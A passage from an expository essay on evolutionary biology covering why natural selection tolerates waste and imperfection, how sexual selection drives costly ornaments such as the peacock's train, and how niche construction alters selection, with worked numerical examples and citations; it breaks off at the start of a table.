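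In bacteria, selection can even act on the energy saved by changing a single amino acid in a protein. A cell uses 71 ATP to make a tryptophan and 12 to make a glycine. Replacing tryptophan with glycine in a protein with 10,000 copies per cell saves about 0.002% of the cell's energy budget, enough for selection to favour the change if the effective population exceeds about 40,000. If the cell makes only ten copies, the population must exceed 40 million. As expected, the amino acids in the proteins that *E. coli* makes in bulk take nearly 10% less energy to make, on average, than those in its rarer proteins. The difference is only 1% in baker's yeast but 3% in a flour beetle, which has smaller populations than yeast, so population size cannot be the whole explanation.

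These ATP estimates are in dispute. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, argues that *E. coli* could meet them only if it got about 120 ATP from each glucose, which is thermodynamically impossible. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* puts Lynch and Marinov's figure for an amino acid at no less than 84 times the ATP that *E. coli* actually uses to make one. Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Most of Lynch and Marinov's figure is an opportunity cost, meaning the ATP that the cell could have made from the same carbon if it had not built that carbon into protein.

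The conclusion for *E. coli* holds even after a correction of that size. If each gene's burden were a hundredth as large, the average burden would still be over a hundred times the threshold. In large organisms, a smaller burden would make useless genes even harder for selection to remove. But drift can only explain waste that has a small effect on fitness, so it does not explain why yeast ferments or why peacocks grow trains.

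### Evolutionary stalling

A much larger loss of fitness can also persist if mutations elsewhere in the organism bring bigger gains. Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* by damaging the machinery that *E. coli* uses to make proteins. They replaced EF-Tu, an essential protein in that machinery, with versions from four other bacterial species and a reconstructed ancestral version. A sixth strain kept the *E. coli* version as a control. Two of the replacements changed fitness by 3% or less, one lowered it by 19%, and two lowered it by about 35%.

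They then grew ten populations of each strain for 1,000 generations in a rich broth, where cells must make proteins quickly and accurately to grow fast. They sequenced the DNA of six populations per strain every 100 generations.

In the three badly damaged strains, 27 helpful mutations appeared in the genes for making proteins, and 14 of them spread to the whole population. Those 14 took over after 300 generations on average, and only one did so after generation 600. Helpful mutations in other genes took over after 600 generations on average. The mildly damaged strains acquired no detectable mutations in the protein-making genes.

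The repairs stopped before they were complete. In at least three populations, cells with a second repair began to spread but then lost out to cells with improvements elsewhere. At the end, 13 of the 20 populations from the two worst-damaged strains were still less fit than the control, by about 0.5% on average. Venkataram and colleagues estimate that the remaining damage reduced fitness by 0.5% to 19%, depending on the population. They reached the upper figure by assuming that no mutation outside the recognised protein-making genes helped compensate, so it may be much too high.

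Drift cannot explain why even a 0.5% disadvantage persisted. The populations never fell below about 500,000 cells, so drift should outweigh selection only for disadvantages smaller than about one in 500,000. The repairs failed because bacteria in such a flask rarely exchange genes. If one cell acquires a repair worth 2% and another acquires an unrelated improvement worth 4%, no descendant can inherit both. The second cell's descendants take over, and the repair disappears even though it was useful. Sexual reproduction should reduce the problem, because it can bring two helpful mutations together in one offspring.

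Stalling may be temporary, because smaller improvements have a better chance of spreading as the larger ones run out. But if a changing environment keeps creating opportunities for large gains, some parts could stay unrepaired for a long time.

### Trade-offs between functions

Some imperfections persist because fixing them would make something else worse. A tortoise's shell, for example, protects it but also slows it down. Biologists call a design Pareto-optimal if no change could improve one of its functions without harming another. Such a design can still look wasteful to someone who measures only one function.

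Muscle, for example, exerts less force as it contracts faster, and the shape of that relationship affects both its power and its energy use. McGrath, Johnson and Alvarado (2026), in *Molecular-scale, nonlinear actomyosin binding dynamics drive population-scale adaptation and evolutionary convergence*, describe the shape with a number α. Muscles with a low α are more powerful but use more energy. An earlier survey of 135 measurements from a wide range of species found an average α of about 3.9.

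McGrath and colleagues simulated creatures with different values of α racing each other to food. Without mutation, selection favoured efficient muscles when food was scarce and powerful ones when it was plentiful. With mutation, the surviving populations tended to settle near an α of 4 at all three levels of food supply, which suggests that a compromise between efficiency and power does best over the long run. But natural values vary widely (3.85 ± 2.32 in the survey), so their match with the simulation is less impressive than it first appears.

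Trade-offs may also become more important as a population adapts. *A high-resolution two-step evolution experiment in yeast* found that the first helpful mutations improved both fermentation and respiration. The next ones tended to improve only respiration and often made fermentation worse.

### Slack as insurance

Some of what looks like waste is spare capacity that the organism may need later. In *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression*, Price, Wetmore and colleagues measured how much most of the proteins in *E. coli* benefit the bacterium when it grows on glucose. Genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of protein production, or about 22% after correcting for genes that can stand in for each other. They suggest that at least 13% of the cell's protein is on standby in case conditions change.

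Selection can favour such insurance even if it lowers the average number of offspring. Suppose that one type of plant keeps no reserves and leaves 2 offspring in a normal year but only 0.2 in a drought. Another type keeps reserves and leaves 1.8 in a normal year and 1 in a drought. If one year in ten brings a drought, the type without reserves averages 1.82 offspring a year and the type with reserves only 1.72. But the yearly numbers multiply over generations. After nine normal years and one drought, a plant without reserves has 2⁹ × 0.2, or about 102 descendants, and a plant with reserves has 1.8⁹ × 1, or about 198.

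If a drought comes only once in twenty years, the plants without reserves outcompete those with them. However often droughts come, the plants without reserves become more common in every normal year, so in a small population the plants with reserves may die out before the drought that would have favoured them.

Geerat Vermeij, who argues that selection favours power, also thinks that most organisms operate comfortably within their limits most of the time. In his view, selection acts mainly during occasional emergencies, such as an attack by a predator or a snowstorm that forces sparrows to fight over food. Biological design is therefore usually good enough for an organism's tasks, but not optimal. This would explain why studies of reef fish found that body shape was a poor guide to how the fish swam day to day, when they were not fleeing.

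Engineers build bridges to bear more than the expected load, and the ratio between what a structure can bear and what it normally has to is its safety factor. Vermeij cites safety factors in animals from 1.6 to more than 5. He also cites evidence that limpets have higher safety factors where the dangers are more variable. We would expect this pattern if the extra strength is insurance, but there is no obvious reason for it if the extra strength is just waste that selection has failed to remove.

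In *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation*, the plant biologist Olivier Hamant (2024) claims that plants are robust because they are inefficient, and that high robustness and high efficiency are incompatible. He points to random, slow and redundant processes throughout plant biology, and notes that photosynthesis wastes more than 98% of the solar energy plants receive.

If "efficiency" means yield, Hamant has a good case that selection does not always maximise it. But selection favours insurance that raises fitness over the long run, as the drought example shows, and Hamant himself writes that evolution selects for fitness. His examples therefore count against step 1 of the argument, that selection favours efficient designs, without showing that selection favours inefficiency as such.

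The photosynthesis figure is also weak evidence that plants trade efficiency for robustness. A plant short of water or nitrogen may gain little from using more sunlight. Supporting Hamant's claim would require evidence that plants that waste less sunlight cope worse with drought, disease or other disturbances.

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues are more cautious in a later article, *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (2026). They discuss seed dormancy and other traits that may disadvantage individuals but help a larger system persist. They accept that ordinary Darwinian theory explains many of these traits well, and offer persistence as an additional way of describing them.

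### How protection lets parts decay

Robustness can also create waste, by reducing the harm a faulty part does. Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, imagines the body gaining an extra defence against cancer. A fault in an older defence would then be less dangerous, so selection against such faults would weaken and the older defences would deteriorate. Frank calls this the paradox of robustness.

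His clearest example comes from computing. Manufacturers once had to make hard drives very reliable, because a failure could destroy all the data on a drive. Later systems spread partly duplicated data over many drives, which made it sensible to use cheap drives that fail more often. Suppose a good drive has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a cheap one costs a third as much and has a 5% chance. If two cheap drives hold the same data and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The pair is safer than the good drive and costs two-thirds as much, so a system can be more efficient with less reliable parts.

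In living things, however, the extra layer may be impossible to remove. Some organisms edit the RNA copies of their genes, changing certain C letters to U before using the copies to make protein. Once a cell has the editing machinery, a mutation that puts a C where the protein requires a U does no harm. Such mutations can accumulate by drift until the cell needs the machinery to function. It then uses energy to correct errors that accumulated only because the machinery was there.

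Frank thinks the logic of the paradox is compelling but admits that good biological examples are hard to find. Biologists would need to show that a new protection appeared and that the older parts then got worse, and they can rarely observe both steps. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* describes a simulation that produced the predicted pattern. When cells could correct mistakes in their starting arrangement, selection put less pressure on the genes that determined it. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how common it is in nature.

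### Close to the limits of physics

The strongest evidence against the view that evolution merely produces designs that are good enough comes from the senses. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, give several examples:

- **Night vision.** On a dark night, people can detect single photons, the smallest possible units of light.
- **Insect eyes.** Insects see almost as sharply as diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through a small opening, allows.
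- **Bacterial navigation.** Bacteria follow chemical trails with a precision that depends on the random arrival of individual molecules at their surface.

Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, explains the insect case with a calculation that Horace Barlow made in the 1950s. An insect's eye consists of many small lenses, each of which supplies one point of the picture. On a round head of radius R, a lens of width d covers an angle of about d/R, so smaller lenses give a finer picture. But diffraction blurs the light over an angle of about λ/d, where λ is its wavelength, so smaller lenses also give a blurrier one. The best compromise is roughly where the two angles are equal:

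d/R = λ/d, so d = √(λR)

The best lens is about 22 micrometres wide for a head with a radius of 1 millimetre and light with a wavelength of half a micrometre. An insect with a head four times as large should have lenses twice as wide. Barlow measured insects in a Cambridge museum and found that lens size does grow with the square root of head size.

Flies also come close to the limit that noise in their light receptors sets on detecting movement. Bialek and his colleagues recorded from a nerve cell in the fly's brain that responds to motion. The cell could distinguish movements that differed by 0.12 degrees, about a tenth of the spacing between neighbouring receptors. For about the first 30 milliseconds of the response, its performance was within a factor of two of the limit.

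Bauer and colleagues argue that many near-optimal designs need little fine-tuning. They are replying to a common objection that evolution could not find fine-tuned designs, and that living things vary too much to be fine-tuned anyway. They calculated how performance depends on the details in five systems, including eyes, fly embryos and the nerve cells that control a crab's feeding rhythm. In the model of the crab's nerve cells, some combinations of properties could vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm. Selection can therefore keep performance close to the optimum while many of the details drift.

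In the human retina, for example, the receptors lie in a fairly disordered pattern, whereas an insect's form a neat grid. A grid captures the most information, but in Bauer and colleagues' model even a completely random arrangement is only a few percent worse over a wide range of conditions. The same disorder would be more harmful to insects, because each receptor has its own lens, and moving the lenses closer together or farther apart would make them the wrong size.

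The same calculations help explain why small imperfections survive even in excellent designs. Near an optimum, the loss of fitness from an error grows with the square of its size. If an error of 10% in some trait reduces fitness by 1%, an error of 0.1% reduces it by only one part in a million, which is too little for selection to correct in the mammal population described earlier.

The best examples come from the senses, probably for two reasons. An animal that sees better can find food and mates in more conditions, so the benefit may be large. Researchers can also use physics to work out what perfect performance would be, and few other traits have such a clear standard. The examples show that selection can bring some functions close to perfection, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Even among insects, Bialek expects only large, slow ones that fly in bright sunshine to reach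 the diffraction limit. In dim light, larger lenses do better because they catch more photons, and in fast flight, motion blurs the picture anyway.

A system can also perform close to a physical limit without having a high yield. The receptors that detect single photons are among the cells that use the most energy in the human body. Bialek says nobody yet knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit of seeing in the dark.

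## Sexual selection and costly display

A peacock's train weighs about 300 grams and can be more than 1.5 metres long. Darwin explained it by arguing that a trait can lower survival and still spread if it brings enough extra matings. Suppose half of plain males survive to breed and each survivor fathers four offspring, while only 40% of ornamented males survive but each survivor fathers six. Plain males then average 2 offspring and ornamented males 2.4, so the ornament spreads.

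Males can gain matings by defeating rivals or by attracting females. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin noted that the male Argus pheasant displays his finest feathers only during courtship, and concluded that their sole function is to charm females. Darwin's theory of female choice had few supporters for many years. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) say this was mainly because he did not explain why females prefer ornamented males. Alfred Russel Wallace thought that natural selection would keep females' choices sensible, and that if they seemed to choose beauty, it was because beautiful males were usually healthy.

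In *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (1982), Malte Andersson tested whether females choose males by their tails. Male long-tailed widowbirds grow tails about half a metre long, and females nest in the males' territories. Andersson caught 36 males in Kenya and divided them into groups of four. In each group, he cut one male's tail to about 14 centimetres and lengthened another's by about 25 centimetres by gluing on feathers. To control for the effects of handling, he cut the third male's tail and glued it back at its original length, and he left the fourth male's tail alone. Males with lengthened tails gained about two new nests each, while males given each of the other treatments averaged one or fewer. Males with shortened tails still held their territories, which suggests that long tails serve more to attract females than to deter rivals. The females preferred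 tails longer than any male normally grows, so something other than female preference must keep tails from getting longer.

### How preference and ornament drive each other

R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, saw that female preferences also need an evolutionary explanation. A female who chooses a long-tailed male tends to have long-tailed sons, and daughters who share her preference. Genes for long tails and genes for the preference therefore end up in the same individuals. When long-tailed males have more offspring, the preference spreads along with the tail, which makes long tails even more successful. Fisher expected this runaway process to continue until the harm to survival outweighed the mating advantage.

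Mark Kirkpatrick (1982) modelled the process in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Female Choice* with two genes, one for an ornament that only males show and one for a preference that only females show. Choosing costs the female nothing. As an illustration, suppose that ornamented males are 20% less likely than plain ones to survive to breed. Choosy females favour an ornamented male over a plain one by four to one, and other females mate at random. If a share p of females are choosy and ornamented males are still rare, an ornamented male's expected matings, relative to a plain male's, are:

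0.8 × (1 − p + 4p) = 0.8(1 + 3p)

This is more than 1 if p is above 1/12, so the ornament can start to spread when only about 8% of females are choosy. As ornamented males become common, they share the choosy females and each gains less, so the ornament reaches every male only if more than about 27% of females are choosy. Between those figures it settles at an intermediate level. For example, if 17.5% of females are choosy, half of the males carry it. There is therefore a line of possible equilibria, and selection does not favour one point on it over another.

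Russell Lande (1981) found a similar line in *Models of Speciation by Sexual Selection on Polygenic Traits*, which deals with traits such as tail length that many genes affect. One version of his model uses these symbols:

- **z** is the average size of the ornament.
- **y** is the average preference, measured as how much bigger than average females like a male's ornament to be.
- **θ** is the ornament size that is best for survival.
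- **b** is the strength of sexual selection, and **c** is the strength of natural selection.
- **G** is the genetic variance of the ornament, which measures how much males differ in it because of their genes.
- **B** is the genetic covariance of ornament and preference, which measures how strongly the genes for the two go together.

The net selection on the ornament, β, is the pull of female choice minus the pull of survival:

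β = by − c(z − θ)

Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, give the change in each average per generation:

change in z = ½Gβ

change in y = ½Bβ

The halves are there because only one sex shows each trait. Selection does not act on the preference directly, so the preference changes only because its genes go together with those for the ornament. Both changes stop when β is zero, which gives the line of equilibria in the form used in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*:

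z = θ + (b/c)y

If a 20-centimetre tail is best for survival but females prefer tails 30 centimetres longer than average, the average tail will stay at 50 centimetres when natural and sexual selection are equally strong.

Whether a population that is off the line moves back to it depends on how β changes. Over one generation, β changes by b times the change in y, minus c times the change in z, which comes to ½β(bB − cG). If bB is smaller than cG, β shrinks and the population settles on the line. Runaway happens when it is larger, which is the same as:

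B/G > c/b

B/G is the change in the preference per unit change in the ornament. Suppose b and c are both 0.05 and G is 4. If B is 2, β shrinks by 5% per generation. If B is 6, β grows by 5% per generation and is about 11 times as strong after 50 generations. Runaway can also shrink an ornament. Mead and Arnold suspect that settling on the line is more common in nature, because runaway requires more extreme genetic values.

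Both models assume that females lose nothing by choosing, but a female who inspects ten males before mating spends time and energy, and may meet a predator. On the line of equilibria nothing favours the preference, so even a small loss from choosing will gradually weaken it. Mead and Arnold report that such losses can reduce the line to a single equilibrium, sometimes with no preference and no exaggerated ornament. However, later models that include these losses have also produced lasting ornaments, runaway, and endless cycles in which ornaments grow and shrink. If females lose something by choosing, a preference is easier to explain when they also gain something from it, such as healthier offspring.

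### The handicap principle

The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in *Mate selection – a selection for a handicap* (1975) that females get reliable information about a male's quality from traits that handicap him. Any male would benefit from seeming healthy, so females should ignore signals that are easy to fake. Zahavi thought a long train is hard to fake because it endangers the bird that carries it, so a male who has survived with one has passed a test of his quality. The economist Thorstein Veblen had explained the luxuries of the rich in much the same way.

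Critics replied that the female's sons would inherit the handicap along with the good genes. Richard Dawkins joked that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. The idea failed in the first mathematical models, even when only sons inherited the handicap. In 1977 Zahavi suggested instead that males adjust the size of their display to their condition, because a display of a given size harms a weak male more than a strong one.

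Alan Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) turned that suggestion into a model. Each male chooses how much to advertise, females judge his quality only from the advertisement, and extra advertising harms low-quality males more. At equilibrium, better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that honesty "necessitates waste", and many biologists took the model as proof of the handicap principle.

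Penn and Számadó accept that honest signals can evolve in this way but reject Grafen's conclusion about waste. They think signals stay honest because signallers face different trade-offs. In a hypothetical example, a long tail brings any male extra matings worth 6 offspring. The losses it causes are also measured in offspring.

| Cost to a healthy male | Cost to a sickly male | Who grows a long tail? |
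|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Only healthy males |
| 4 | 4 | All males |
| 8 | 8 | No males |
| 0 | 8 | Only healthy males |

When growing a long tail reduces every male's offspring by 4, females can't use the tail to tell healthy males from sickly ones. In the last row, females can trust the tail even though the males who grow it lose no offspring by doing so. The signal stays honest because a sickly male would end up with fewer offspring if he grew a long tail, so he doesn't grow one. Differences in benefit can also keep the signal honest. If every male loses 4 offspring by growing a long tail, but the tail brings a sickly male only 2 extra, he again does better without one.

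Penn and Számadó describe a model of fighting by Magnus Enquist (1985) in which signals can be honest even though they cost nothing to make. Two animals want the same resource, and each can signal that it is strong or weak. A weak animal that claims to be strong may scare off other weak animals, but it also risks a fight with a strong one. If that danger outweighs the gain, weak animals do best to signal that they are weak.

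Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, ran computer simulations of a game in which one animal may beg another for help, to see which kind of signalling is likely to evolve. Costly, fully honest signalling rarely evolved when partly honest signalling was also possible. This result may not apply to courtship, but it is further evidence that honesty doesn't require the large costs Zahavi had in mind.

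Grafen's model also does not resolve the critics' original objection. In his genetic version, a male's quality comes from his environment, so the model cannot show whether good genes make up for sons inheriting a costly ornament. Penn and Számadó know of only one study that addressed whether females share the cost of males' advertising, and it found an honest equilibrium only when they did not.

Penn and Számadó also object to the word "waste". They argue that a train that lowers a peacock's chance of survival but brings him more offspring is an investment, and that selection favours males who invest the right amount. That is a fair point about the individual male, but whether the whole population benefits from the resources its males put into display is a separate question.

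### Arbitrary beauty

The ornithologist Richard Prum thinks that many ornaments signal nothing. In *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (2013), he credits Darwin with the view that mating preferences are aesthetic and evolve together with the ornaments they favour. His book *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017) brought the idea to a wide audience. Prum wants biologists to treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick process as the null model, so that they assume it explains an ornament until they have evidence for another explanation, such as that a blue throat advertises good genes.

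Ornaments can become elaborate without runaway selection. *Darwin Versus Wallace* quotes Prum's argument that random drift can move a population off its line of equilibria, and that the population then evolves towards a different point on the line. Two isolated populations of the same bird species could end up with different ornaments, each preferring its own, even if neither ornament indicates anything about health.

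Biologists reviewed Prum's book much less favourably than the general press did. The blog post *More about sexual selection in the New York Times* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), which agrees with the critics, lists complaints that Prum ignored alternative theories and drew an unjustified connection between mate choice in birds and women's rights. Calling a theory the null model doesn't make it likely to be true, and a study with too few birds may miss a real link between an ornament and health. The Lande–Kirkpatrick process also requires that being choosy reduces the chooser's own survival and fertility little or not at all, which researchers have to establish for each species.

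Some evidence suggests that ornaments are not arbitrary. Penn and Számadó report that males with larger ornaments often survive better than other males. This would be expected if only males in good condition can grow large ornaments, but surprising if ornament size had nothing to do with health. Still, an ornament could begin as a sign of health and then grow beyond what is needed to show it. Fisher himself thought that females might use ornaments as a rough guide to health, and Mead and Arnold found that runaway selection is possible even in models where ornaments indicate good genes. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of an ornament each process explains, and the answer probably varies between species.

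### What a peacock pays

The drawbacks of the most famous ornament, the peacock's train, are hard to find. The University of Leeds' *Peacock's train is not such a drag* (2014) describes an experiment in which the biologist Graham Askew filmed five peacocks taking off, clipped their trains, and filmed them again. He calculated the power each bird used to accelerate and climb during its first two wingbeats, and found no significant difference after clipping. A wind tunnel test showed that the train doubles the bird's drag, but overcoming drag takes only a tiny part of the power used in take-off.

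Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016), in *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, measured the energy peacocks use to move on the ground and found that birds with trains used less than birds without them. Predators don't seem to single out males with long trains. The literature review in *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers* found no evidence that the trains put males in extra danger, and leopards in one region killed far fewer peafowl than expected from the birds' numbers.

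These findings make the peacock a poor example of a male that risks death to attract mates, but they don't show that the train is no burden. Five birds are too few to reveal a small difference, and an extra 1% risk of death each year could matter to selection while being almost impossible to detect. Askew points out that the train might make flight less stable. Peacocks may also have evolved stronger muscles or other features that help them carry it. Clipping the train leaves those features in place, so comparing flight before and after clipping doesn't measure the resources needed to build and maintain them. Growing the feathers also uses about 3% of a male's daily energy.

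### Effects on the population

Competition for mates can use up resources that a population needs to survive. Martins, Puckett and colleagues looked for this effect in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (2018), which covers 93 species of these small, hard-shelled crustaceans that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. Males have longer shells than females, with room for large sex organs that include a muscular sperm pump. The difference between male and female shells therefore roughly measures how much males invest in reproduction.

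Species with the highest male investment had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, compared with 0.06 for those with the lowest. At those rates, about 4% of high-investment species would last five million years, against about 74% of low-investment species. The link remained when the researchers accounted for how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to. They found similar results using fossil records from Alabama.

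This evidence is unusually direct, since most studies of sexual selection and extinction have to rely on signs such as falling numbers in living species. But it is a correlation, and something else about the high-investment species may have made them vulnerable. The males' investment was in sperm competition, in which the sperm of different males compete to fertilise the same eggs. Living relatives of these ostracods show no sign of using their shells to attract females. The study therefore supports the idea that competition for fertilisation can endanger a species, but it is weaker evidence about display itself.

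An experiment on flour beetles found the opposite effect. Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues, in *Sexual selection protects against extinction* (2015), kept beetles for almost seven years under strong or weak sexual selection, in two separate designs:

- **Sex ratio.** Some populations had 90 males and 10 females, and others had 10 males and 90 females. This lasted 54 generations.
- **Number of mates.** Some females lived with five males and others with only one. This lasted 45 generations.

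The researchers matched the populations' effective sizes so that drift would be about equally strong in each. They then mated brothers with sisters, generation after generation. Inbreeding exposes harmful mutations that usually stay hidden because an animal has a working copy of the same gene from its other parent.

Families with a history of strong sexual selection lasted 8.87 generations on average, and those with a history of weak sexual selection lasted 6.33. All 108 weak-selection families had died out after ten generations of inbreeding, while 8 of the 108 strong-selection families were still breeding after twenty. Lumley and colleagues' explanation is that many different mutations can put a beetle in poor condition, which makes it worse at winning mates. When males have to compete, fewer of those mutations reach the next generation.

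Sexual selection helped remove harmful mutations in some earlier studies of mites, flies and dung beetles, but other fly experiments found no benefit. In one of them, mutated populations did better after 60 generations if sexual selection had been kept weak. Lumley and colleagues suggest that males had evolved traits that helped them compete but harmed females, which hid the benefit. They enforced two generations of monogamy before their own tests to avoid this problem. The benefits may also be temporary in some settings. West (2025), in *Sexual selection matters in genetic rescue but productivity benefits fade over time*, found that struggling populations benefited more from added beetles with a history of sexual selection, but that this advantage did not last.

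The ostracod and beetle results are compatible, because competition among males can remove harmful mutations and also divert resources from survival. The beetles were inbred in a laboratory, and inbreeding makes it a great advantage to carry fewer harmful mutations. Ostracod species had to survive millions of years of changing conditions, which might have wiped out those with few spare resources. A moderate amount of competition may be safest. *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* (Martins, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) found that both very high and very low male investment became rarer across a mass extinction.

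### Display and the demand for resources

Display can lower a population's yield even when each male displays as much as is best for his own reproduction. Suppose that ten peacocks compete for ten peahens, each of which raises four chicks without help from the father. The males average four chicks each whether their trains are short or long, so if they all double the length of their trains, they use more food and produce no more chicks. A male who keeps a short train saves food but loses matings to his rivals. Tall trunks lower a forest's yield in the same way. This is a further reason to doubt step 1 of the argument, that selection favours efficient designs. However, the beetle results suggest that competition between males may improve the health of later generations, which would offset some of the loss.

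Display can also give an animal a use for food that it would otherwise leave alone. Suppose a male needs 10 units of food to stay healthy and gains nothing from an eleventh. Once females compare ornaments, he can use any surplus to grow a bigger one. A male with 15 units has 5 left for display and can grow a bigger ornament than a rival with 12, who has only 2. If food becomes more plentiful and every male gets 30, they all have 20 left for display, but any male who finds 31 still has an advantage. Competition may therefore make more food useful to him however much he already has, even though he needs only 10 units for nourishment.

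Ornaments can't grow indefinitely, because a bird can carry only so many feathers, and at some point the harm to survival outweighs the gain in matings. These limits may be looser where natural selection is weak. In a video essay on mate choice, Tim Tyler gives the example of islands without predators, and worries that future humans could face similarly weak selection. Some displays also use few resources, because a signal can be reliable without using up much of an honest sender's resources. How much display increases a species' consumption therefore depends on what its females prefer. For example, a preference for long trains requires extra feathers, while a preference for a particular shade of blue might require almost no extra resources.

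## Niche construction: how organisms change what selection favours

Peahens are part of the environment in which peacocks are selected, so if the hens' tastes change, selection favours different trains. Organisms can also change which traits selection favours by altering their physical surroundings. Darwin gave an early example in a book about earthworms. Earthworms drag leaves underground, mix them with soil, and leave casts on which microbes grow. Over many generations this changes the structure and chemistry of the soil, so a young worm starts life in ground that its ancestors have altered.

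Earthworms evolved from animals that lived in water, and they still produce a lot of dilute urine, as freshwater animals do. On land, that ought to dry them out. The physiologist J. Scott Turner argued in *The Extended Organism* (2000) that earthworms survive because their digging and casting make the water in soil easier to absorb. A kidney that saved water would greatly help a worm in dry, unworked soil, but much less in soil that worms have worked.

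In niche construction, organisms alter their surroundings, the alteration lasts or recurs, and it changes which traits selection favours in later generations. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, give two criteria for it. The organism must significantly change its environment, and the change must affect selection on some population. If that population also evolves in response, a third criterion is met, which shows that niche construction has affected evolution. They concede that for many nests and burrows, nobody has yet demonstrated this response.

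### What later generations inherit

Some alterations barely outlast the organism that made them, but they can still affect selection if every generation makes them again. Young spiders, for example, inherit genes for building webs and soon make their own. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996), in *Niche Construction*, give the example of *Cyclosa* spiders, which distract hungry birds with dummy spiders they build in their webs.

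Other alterations last. A beaver's dam and the lake behind it may remain after the beavers that built them have died, and they then affect later beavers. Biologists use the term "ecological inheritance" for the altered surroundings that earlier generations leave to later ones.

Ecological inheritance does not follow family lines. A worm benefits from improved soil whether its own ancestors or their neighbours did the work. The influence of distant generations can also fade more slowly than genetic influence does. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (Fogarty and Wade, 2022) models each generation's contribution to a resource as shrinking by a constant factor over time. If a fifth of the effect wears off per generation, work done ten generations ago still has about 11% of its original effect. By comparison, an ancestor ten generations back contributes on average about 0.1% of an individual's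 genes.

People pass on altered environments too, and the best-studied case is dairying. All human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can, and they are more common in populations with a history of dairy farming. Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014), in *The Niche Construction Perspective*, describe research which found that people began keeping herds for milk when most adults could not digest lactose, and that the presence of milk then favoured the gene variants for adult digestion. Many biologists had previously thought that the variants spread first and dairying followed.

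An activity can also affect selection on a gene less directly. *Cultural niche construction and human evolution* (Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman, 2001) describes West African farmers who cleared rainforest to grow yams. The clearings held standing water, where malaria-carrying mosquitoes bred. The increase in malaria strengthened selection for the sickle-cell variant, which protects people who have one copy but causes disease in those who have two. Rainfall also affects how much water stands in the clearings, so the number of yam farmers alone is a poor guide to the strength of selection.

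### Two genes and a resource

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1996) modelled such chains in *The evolutionary consequences of niche construction*, using a population with two genes. One gene affects the amount of a resource, such as topsoil, in the environment. The other gene has two variants: *A*, which is fitter when the resource is common, and *a*, which is fitter when it is rare.

In the simplest version, the resource level R is the average share of builders in the population over a fixed number of past generations. If nothing else affects the second gene, selection favours A whenever R is above one half.

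Because R depends on the past, A starts and stops spreading late. Suppose R is an average over 20 generations, and builders increase by 5 percentage points a generation until everyone builds. Builders make up half of the population in generation 10, but R doesn't pass one half until generation 20. For those ten generations, selection still favours a even though most organisms build, which is an example of evolutionary inertia. Suppose everyone then builds until R reaches its maximum, and builders then decline at the same pace. R stays above one half for about ten generations after builders fall below half of the population, so A keeps spreading, which is an example of evolutionary momentum.

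A delay can also prevent the response. If A is rare and selection works against it while the topsoil accumulates, A may disappear before the soil is good enough to favour it.

A fuller version, which the same researchers published in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology* (1999), lets the resource renew itself and decay without the organisms' help. In the notation of their 2001 article:

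Rₜ = k₁Rₜ₋₁(1 − cxₜ) + k₂xₜ + k₃

Here xₜ is the share of the population with the trait that affects the resource. The fraction k₁ of the resource survives from one generation to the next, k₂ measures how much the trait adds, c measures how much the trait uses up, and k₃ is the amount that arrives independently of the trait.

Suppose the trait is a habit of heavy feeding, with k₁ = 0.9, k₂ = 0, k₃ = 0.1 and c = 0.2. If no one has the habit, R settles at 1. If everyone has it, R settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.36, which is below one half, so selection switches from favouring A to favouring a. Heavy feeding can therefore create an advantage for whatever copes best with scarcity.

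Variants that would otherwise be harmful can also spread. In a simplified example where each organism carries one copy of each gene, variant A has a basic fitness of 0.98 and variant a has 1, so A would normally die out. The resource adds 0.1R to A's fitness and 0.1(1 − R) to a's, so A is fitter whenever R is above 0.6. If the builders keep R above that level, A takes over.

A gene for building may spread even when building harms the builder. Silver and Di Paolo (2006), in *Spatial effects favour the evolution of niche construction*, simulated organisms that mainly affect their own neighbourhood. Where builders cluster, the local resource favours gene variant A, so the building gene and A tend to end up in the same individuals. As A spreads, it carries the building gene along. Similarly, in Fisher's runaway process, a preference spreads alongside the ornament it favours.

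The 2001 article replaces the building gene with a habit that people learn. When children copy their parents without favouring either habit, the results resemble those of the genetic models. When children favour one habit, construction can have a much larger or smaller effect, depending on which one they favour.

These models show that delays and reversals are possible, but not that they are common. Laland, Matthews and Feldman acknowledge that measuring how much niche construction matters in wild populations remains a pressing challenge.

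### Who pays for building

Building takes time and energy, and others may use the result. Krakauer, Page and Erwin (2009), in *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction*, analyse when niche construction can persist despite this problem. Suppose one member of a group of ten builds something, has 2 fewer offspring as a result, and produces benefits worth 10 offspring. Whether building persists depends on how much of the benefit the builder keeps.

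| Share the builder keeps | Builder's net gain | Gain to each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
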